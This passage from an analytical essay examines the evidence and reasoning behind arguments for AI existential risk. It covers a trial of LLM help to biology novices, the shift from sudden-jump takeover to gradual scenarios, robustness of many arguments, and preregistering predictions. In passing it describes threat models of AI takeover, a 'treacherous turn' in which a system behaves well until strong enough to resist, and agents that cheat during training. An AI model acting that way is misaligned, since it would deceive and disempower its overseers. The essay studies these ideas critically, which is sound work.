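Deliberate misuse would be more worrying if AI could teach beginners to make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this possibility using harmless substitute tasks. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. About half had only the internet, and the others could also use the best language models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

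Hong and colleagues chose their main measure in advance: whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI help did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Nine successes are too few to establish much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Under the rule, the four-to-five split of the nine successes is weak evidence against a large effect, because it is about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds.

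Other results, however, suggest that AI helped. Of the people with AI help, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the people with AI help reached the stage. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main result.

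The trial weakens one version of the misuse scenario, in which the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn beginners into competent virologists. It isn't evidence about trained biologists who want help, groups that attack computers, or later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They dispute the idea that hands-on skill was the main obstacle in one of the tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI help had requested the right materials but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the rest had failed at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, which raises the success rate from 21% to 41%.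 Much of the failure came from bad advice, and they found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The 41% may overstate how well the other participants would have done with a workable combination, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands.

Later studies haven't settled the matter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) mentions one in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but every task was on a computer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, concludes from a small trial that neither the company's new model nor a competitor's gave novices material help with planning. The sample contained a large outlier, and comparing two models doesn't by itself show how people would have done without either. Reflection's laboratory trials are still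 at an early stage.

The laboratory trial provides no evidence about the other four scenarios. A critic who cited it to show that fear of AI takeover is overblown would be making the reverse of the mistake Nielsen describes.

### Can anyone appraise programmes that share premises?

A critic might object that it is impossible in practice to judge each programme separately, because several scenarios share premises about the goals and capability of AI systems. If a prediction fails, the critic would say, nobody can tell whether the error is in a shared premise or in one specific to that scenario.

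The reply is that people can test shared and distinctive premises separately. The July incident provided evidence about AI systems' goals but almost none about how fast capability grows. The index tracks capability and would look the same whatever goals the systems had. Suppose a proponent thinks there is a 40% chance that advanced AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours and that, if they do, takeover and influence-seeking AIs each have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Each scenario then has a 4% chance of ending in catastrophe overall. Evidence that raises the shared premise to 60% raises both scenarios to 6%. If the shared premise stays at 40%, evidence against a sudden jump in capability that cuts takeover's own 10% to 2% lowers takeover to 0.8% and leaves influence-seeking AIs at 4%.

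Sometimes a prediction depends on both kinds of premise. Suppose someone infers from conflicting goals and a sudden jump that one system will have seized power by a certain date. She is 90% confident in conflicting goals and 50% confident in the jump, and regards them as independent. The date passes without a takeover, so at least one premise is false. By Bayes's theorem, her confidence should fall more in the premise she was less sure of, to 9% for the jump but only to 82% for conflicting goals. The influence-seeking AIs scenario, which needs only conflicting goals, loses about a tenth of its probability.

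This answer depends on her starting probabilities. A sceptic who had been 50% sure of conflicting goals and 90% sure of a jump would apply the same theorem to the same failure and give up the claim about goals instead. Both would be reasoning correctly, and more failures of the same joint prediction wouldn't make them agree. They would need evidence about the goals alone, such as the experiments METR wants, in which researchers change the training data and see whether the agents still cheat.

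## Moving to another argument when one weakens

When an argument for AI existential risk weakens, some of its supporters turn to a different argument and keep the conclusion instead of lowering their estimate of the risk. This can be reasonable or evasive, and telling which requires knowing who changed what, and when.

### From one argument to many

The best-known case concerns the sudden jump in capability. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) compared Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with later arguments. He found that Bostrom focused on the alignment problem, assumed a sudden jump and concluded that an existential catastrophe is likely.

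The jump supported the rest of the argument in several ways. Without it, one system could hardly get far enough ahead of all the others to dominate the world, and people could learn to align AI by trial and error. A "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop, would also be less of a threat, because weaker systems would already have tried it and failed. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), an earlier critique of Bostrom, also treats rapid growth in intelligence as essential to his case. But it describes an accelerating rise, which could be very fast without being a jump.

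By 2019, according to Adamczewski, prominent arguments had dropped one or more of the three features. Christiano and Grace dropped the jump but kept the alignment problem, arguing that misaligned AIs would gradually push human values aside once they had spread through the economy. Others dropped the alignment problem too, and warned about misuse, war between great powers or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski thought these risks would rarely be existential in scale, and that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one.

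Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, noticed the same variety at a 2019 conference. His post *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists six arguments.

1. A superintelligent AI will pursue some goal to the utmost and quickly seize control, and we can't write down a goal that would make this safe.
2. Even if we knew exactly what we wanted, we don't know how to build an AI that tries to do it.
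3. AIs will come to run the economy, and their decisions will become too complex for people to correct.
4. No human being is safe with absolute power, so an AI that faithfully carries out even a kind person's values could lead to a bad future.
5. People could use obedient AI to invent weapons, keep a dictatorship in power or attack infrastructure.
6. AI will change the world so much that it is worth finding out how to steer the change.

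Ngo says a person can believe any one of these arguments without believing the others. But they all support the conclusion that AI safety is a priority, which is much weaker than Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is likely. A 2% chance of extinction would be enough to make safety a priority. So the complaint that proponents changed their reasons and kept their conclusion is only partly right, since some of them still recommended prioritizing safety but gave up the forecast that catastrophe is likely.

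*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with a colleague of Adamczewski's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Garfinkel found the classic arguments convincing at first, but came to think they relied on vague concepts, toy examples and implausible jumps. He also disputed the inference that AI will probably have dangerous goals because most possible goals are dangerous. He pointed out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but engineers don't choose designs at random.

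Garfinkel was more sympathetic to the newer arguments, but many of them consisted of a couple of recent blog posts. If the whole case had rested on those, he would not have felt comfortable advocating millions of dollars of funding. He still supported expanding AI safety research because it was neglected and had plausible ways of doing good.

These three critics' findings aren't independent. Adamczewski acknowledged that many of the ideas in his essay came from Garfinkel, and he thanked Ngo for help with earlier versions. He published the essay "despite significant flaws" because he was starting a new job and didn't expect to have time to revise it.

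### Retreat, emphasis or a moved boundary

The least flattering explanation of the shift is that the old arguments failed and people attached to the conclusion looked for new ones. Ngo writes that when a field's conclusions stay the same while its reasons change, that is a warning sign for motivated cognition (finding reasons for what one already wants to believe), especially when the belief matters socially. He regards the growing number of arguments as weak evidence against their quality.

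He also gives a reason not to make too much of it, which he credits to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have worried that governments would use one deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be far larger than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. An anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have been as divided about its reasons as AI safety researchers are, and would still have been right to worry. The comparison is a good defence of having many arguments at once, but a weaker defence against the charge of retreat, which is about replacing arguments one after another.

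Proponents tend to explain the move as a change of emphasis. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, accepts that some arguments have changed. But he says that for him and various people he knows, the basic argument has stayed fairly constant: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they might have an incentive to disempower humans. He doesn't regard a sudden jump as essential to this, and none of the six premises in his own argument requires a jump or a single dominant system.

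Carlsmith and Adamczewski can both be right. The part of the argument that has stayed constant is a much more modest claim than the argument in *Superintelligence*, where a sudden jump in AI capabilities explained why nobody would correct the problem in time. Someone who believed the modest claim all along has not changed her mind, but she may have lost her best reason for believing it.

The remaining explanation is that the community's boundary moved. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay suggested that some people in 2010 must already have thought that the main risk was bad people using AI. On this account, they didn't change their minds, and may not even have started talking more, but the community came to include them. This explanation fits war and misuse well, since the study of both began outside AI safety.

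These explanations predict different things about individuals.

| Explanation | Reasons given by long-standing members | Their confidence in the conclusion | Reasons given by newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | Change after criticism | Stays the same without new evidence | No clear prediction |
| Change of emphasis | Appear in their early work, though less prominently | Stays roughly the same | Resemble those of older members |
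| Moved boundary | Stay the same | Stays the same | Differ from those of older members |

Telling these explanations apart would require following the same people over many years and recording their reasons as well as their probabilities. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest is the 2020 survey, in which 69% of researchers said they had lowered their estimate for single-system takeover since their first year in the field. Individuals had therefore changed their views, so a moved boundary can't fully explain the shift. But the survey didn't record their reasons, so it can't distinguish retreat from a change of emphasis.

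Old texts give some evidence of whether people have moved between arguments. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a summary of the AI Impacts wiki, lists Bostrom in 2014, Christiano in 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2023 and Yudkowsky in 2024 as having favourably discussed the argument that powerful AI agents will have goals at odds with human welfare. That suggests continuity, although a person can discuss an argument favourably without relying on it.

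Another reader who commented on Adamczewski's essay had the impression that many people motivated by the jump argument thought a jump less than 50% likely but still a danger worth preparing for. If so, they had less to retract than someone who had predicted a jump. A different commenter pointed out that an early worry, whether an AI would keep its values while rewriting itself, was unrelated to sudden growth, whereas the later worry about arms races assumes that people expect sudden growth to reward whoever moves first.

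### The same move under different descriptions

A proponent might give up the sudden jump and instead expect many influence-seeking AIs to gain power gradually. If the field is one research programme, whether that proponent has left it depends on whether the jump belonged to its hard core or its protective belt. On Adamczewski's reading, the jump was so central to Bostrom's argument that it looks like part of the core, and anyone who drops it has left the programme. On Carlsmith's reading, it was part of the belt, so replacing it is an ordinary repair. Lakatos held that a programme's adherents decide what belongs to the core, but Bostrom's readers never announced which claims they would refuse to give up, so each side can put the jump wherever it suits them.

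A proponent who turns instead to the argument from deliberate misuse also gives up the premise that AI systems have goals that conflict with ours. If any core survives that change, it can be little more than the conclusion that AI poses an existential risk.

In a research tradition, both changes are normal development, provided that proponents count the explanations they have lost.

If the scenarios belong to separate programmes, turning from single-system takeover to misuse means abandoning one programme for a rival. There is nothing shameful in this, and leading conditioning theorists did the same when they left for cognitive psychology. But the proponent can't count the old programme's successes in favour of the new one. Moving from takeover to influence-seeking AIs is less drastic, since both can belong to the smaller programme about misaligned agents, and evidence about conflicting goals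 still counts.

### Do many arguments make a conclusion robust?

Proponents can say that a conclusion is safer to believe when several arguments lead to it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) defends the claim of AI risk in this way. It considers the objection that no developer would gain a decisive advantage if AI improved slowly, and replies that even human-level AI could give one party enormous power. It concludes that, whatever the method, AI systems may have more ways to dominate than humans do.

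The philosopher William Wimsatt worked out when such reasoning is sound. Wimsatt (2012), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, a paper from 1981, calls a result robust if people reach it by several independent methods. A long chain of reasoning becomes less reliable with every step, because one error can ruin it. Separate derivations have the opposite effect, because the result loses its support only if all of them fail. If each of $m$ derivations has a probability $p$ of failing, and the failures are independent, the probability that they all fail is $p^m$. For three derivations that each have a 30% chance of failing, it is

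$$0.3^3=2.7\%$$

Now suppose that all three use the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, and that each has a further 12.5% chance of failing if the assumption is true. Each derivation still fails 30% of the time, but the probability that they all fail is

$$0.2+0.8\times 0.125^3\approx 20.2\%$$

A reader who looked only at the number of derivations would think the result more than seven times safer than it is.

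Wimsatt gives a real example from biology, the study of group selection, which is natural selection between groups of organisms rather than between individuals. By the late 1970s, biologists had published twelve mathematical models of it, nearly all of which implied that it rarely matters. Then Michael Wade tested it on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm individual selection. He went back to the models and found five common assumptions, all unrealistic and all unfavourable to group selection. Every model included at least three of them, and five included them all. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although reproduction has much more effect on selection. The modellers included supporters of group selection as well as sceptics, so bias towards a conclusion doesn't explain the error. Wimsatt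 blames a shared habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals.

The arguments for AI existential risk are only partly independent. Single-system takeover, influence-seeking AIs and drift all require powerful AI and conflicting goals, and Ngo says that most of the arguments on his list originate from or build on the one about maximisers. The 2023 survey lists only ways for machines to dominate, all of which assume that machines would want to. AI-worsened war is more independent because it doesn't need that premise, but all five scenarios assume that nobody stops the disaster in time. They may also reflect a shared habit of thought, because people who look for routes to catastrophe will find more of them than people who look equally hard for ways to recover.

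Different premises don't guarantee independence either. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that lines of evidence that rest on different materials, assumptions or theories can together support a hypothesis less than one would expect. For example, one witness's choice of a suspect from a police line-up is evidence of guilt, but if a hundred witnesses who only glimpsed the culprit all pick the same man, the most likely explanation may be that something about the line-up made him stand out.

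Harris (2021) argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that an influential defence of robustness across models that all contain false assumptions relies on an unachievable kind of probabilistic independence. Lehtinen, who co-wrote that defence, accepts the criticism in *Derivational Robustness and Independence* (2024) but thinks agreement between models can still raise confidence a little without full independence. On this view, high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. By that standard, the variety of arguments could justify somewhat more concern about AI, but not the near-certainty that some proponents express.

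Robustness also requires the evidence to support a single result. Two telescopes confirm each other if they show a planet in the same place. If one shows a planet and the other a comet somewhere else, both support the claim that there is something in the sky, but neither observation makes the other more credible. War and takeover are different events, like the planet and the comet. Five independent routes to doom with a 1% chance each give a total chance of about 4.9%, which is higher than the chance of any one route but doesn't make the case for doom robust.

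### Can anyone refute a family of arguments?

Critics see the same variety as a way to avoid refutation. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is no standard argument to answer and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their complaint describes the difficulty fairly. They answered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the closest thing to a standard case. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found that book less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writings, with premises they had not fully explained, which makes it hard for a critic to tell whether those premises have failed.

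As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the broader charge that claims about AI destroying humanity are unfalsifiable. He also holds that they contradict themselves, because they imagine a system that is able to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following would derail it. These charges are hard to reconcile, because a claim that contradicts itself is already refuted. The contradiction may also come from mixing two arguments. A theory of war needs a faulty system but not superintelligence, while a theory of takeover needs a very capable system with the wrong goal, which does not make it stupid.

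The better reply to the charge of unfalsifiability is that critics can refute the arguments in the family one at a time. Evidence could show that capability rises too steadily for a sudden takeover, or that AI gives terrorists no useful help. Because the arguments describe separate scenarios, refuting one should lower confidence in the whole family by whatever that argument contributed. The family would be unfalsifiable only if proponents kept their overall confidence the same no matter which arguments were refuted.

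People can move to another argument without intending to, because they can always think of new scenarios. Suppose a proponent gives 18% to five known scenarios and 4% to routes that nobody has described yet, for a total of 22%. Evidence then cuts one of the five from 4% to almost nothing, which leaves a little over 18%. Later she reads a persuasive account of a new route and gives it 3%. Most of that 3% should come out of the 4% she had set aside for undescribed routes, so her total should hardly change. Adding the full 3% would count the new route twice. She should raise the total only if the account shows that she had set aside too little.

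### Three checks on a change of argument

A proponent who changes arguments can meet the suspicion of retreat in three ways.

- **The new argument came first.** Someone stated it before the old one weakened, so it wasn't invented to rescue the conclusion.
- **It makes its own predictions.** Observations could count against it separately, and at least some of them would surprise people who expect no catastrophe.
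- **Confidence changed.** The proponent lowered her estimate when the old argument failed, or can point to new evidence that made up the difference.

An argument that fails the first check can still be sound, since people often think of a better reason only after someone has attacked the old one. But it needs support from later evidence. The checks apply to sceptics too. Suppose someone used to dismiss the risk on the grounds that machines would never write fluent prose, and now dismisses it on the grounds that fluent machines have no goals. They have also kept a conclusion while changing the reason.

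The timing is fairly favourable to the move from sudden to gradual scenarios, because the gradual argument came years before the recent evidence that capability has risen steadily. A reader of Adamczewski's essay traced the argument to Christiano's *Three Impacts of Machine Intelligence*, a blog post from 2014, the year *Superintelligence* came out. But the idea of a sudden jump had already been criticised by then, since the economist Robin Hanson attacked it in a public debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. The arguments about misuse and accidental war are older than either the sudden or the gradual argument.

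Predictions are a harder test. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that if progress is gradual, people should see small versions of safety problems before extreme ones. He took this as a reason to worry less, since people would have time to respond and institutions could prepare. A proponent of gradual scenarios also expects these small failures, so incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face don't settle the disagreement.

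The two sides disagree about what happens after a failure. Garfinkel's reasoning suggests that repairs will mostly keep up. One reply to Adamczewski's essay predicts that people will see early misalignment but find it hard to fix, and will go on using the systems because they are "aligned enough" to be useful. Another describes decades of worsening accidents in which some countries ban the research and others accelerate it. Anyone can check these predictions. The gradual scenarios lose support if developers repair each kind of failure and the repairs hold in more capable systems. They gain support, and a sudden-jump theory does not, if the same failures keep returning at higher stakes and companies deploy the systems anyway.

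Nobody can say whether the field passes the check on confidence. The fall in estimates for takeover in the 2020 survey doesn't help, because those estimates were conditional on a catastrophe. Garfinkel passes as an individual, since he said openly that he now found the case weaker. Carlsmith raised his estimate of catastrophe by 2070 from about 5% in April 2021 to more than 10% in May 2022. He had never relied on a jump, so he had no reason to lower his estimate on that account. But he doesn't say in the note announcing the change which of his six premises had become more likely.

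### Writing the prediction down first

Disputes about who believed what in 2014 are hard to settle from memory. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem through preregistration. They publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data, so that they can't quietly choose a different question afterwards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes the same practice for alignment research, as part of a code of eight principles. Under the code, researchers would also keep an up-to-date register of their uncertainties, label conjecture as conjecture and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim.

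Navaie checked ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks with some substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone, whereas the registered plan calls for at least 30 papers and a second coder.

Navaie's code mainly concerns research claims that AI systems are safe, and reviewers following it treat every such claim as though it were false. Proponents could apply the same discipline to claims that AI is dangerous by publishing their probability for each scenario, the premises behind it and the observations that would change it. For example, a proponent might give single-system takeover a 4% probability and commit to halving it if AI systems come to do most AI research and capability still rises at the old rate for two years.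 If that happened and she then shifted her argument to the misuse of AI, anyone could check whether she had lowered her total risk estimate.

Carlsmith's report already does some of this. He gives a probability for each of his six premises, and he chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. But he can't use a deadline nearly fifty years away to decide when to revise in the meantime, which is when proponents are likely to change arguments. Shorter-term forecasts would help, such as whether a given kind of failure will recur within two years of a developer announcing a fix. Proponents can't preregister a scenario they haven't thought of, so the record should also include a probability for undiscovered routes to catastrophe.
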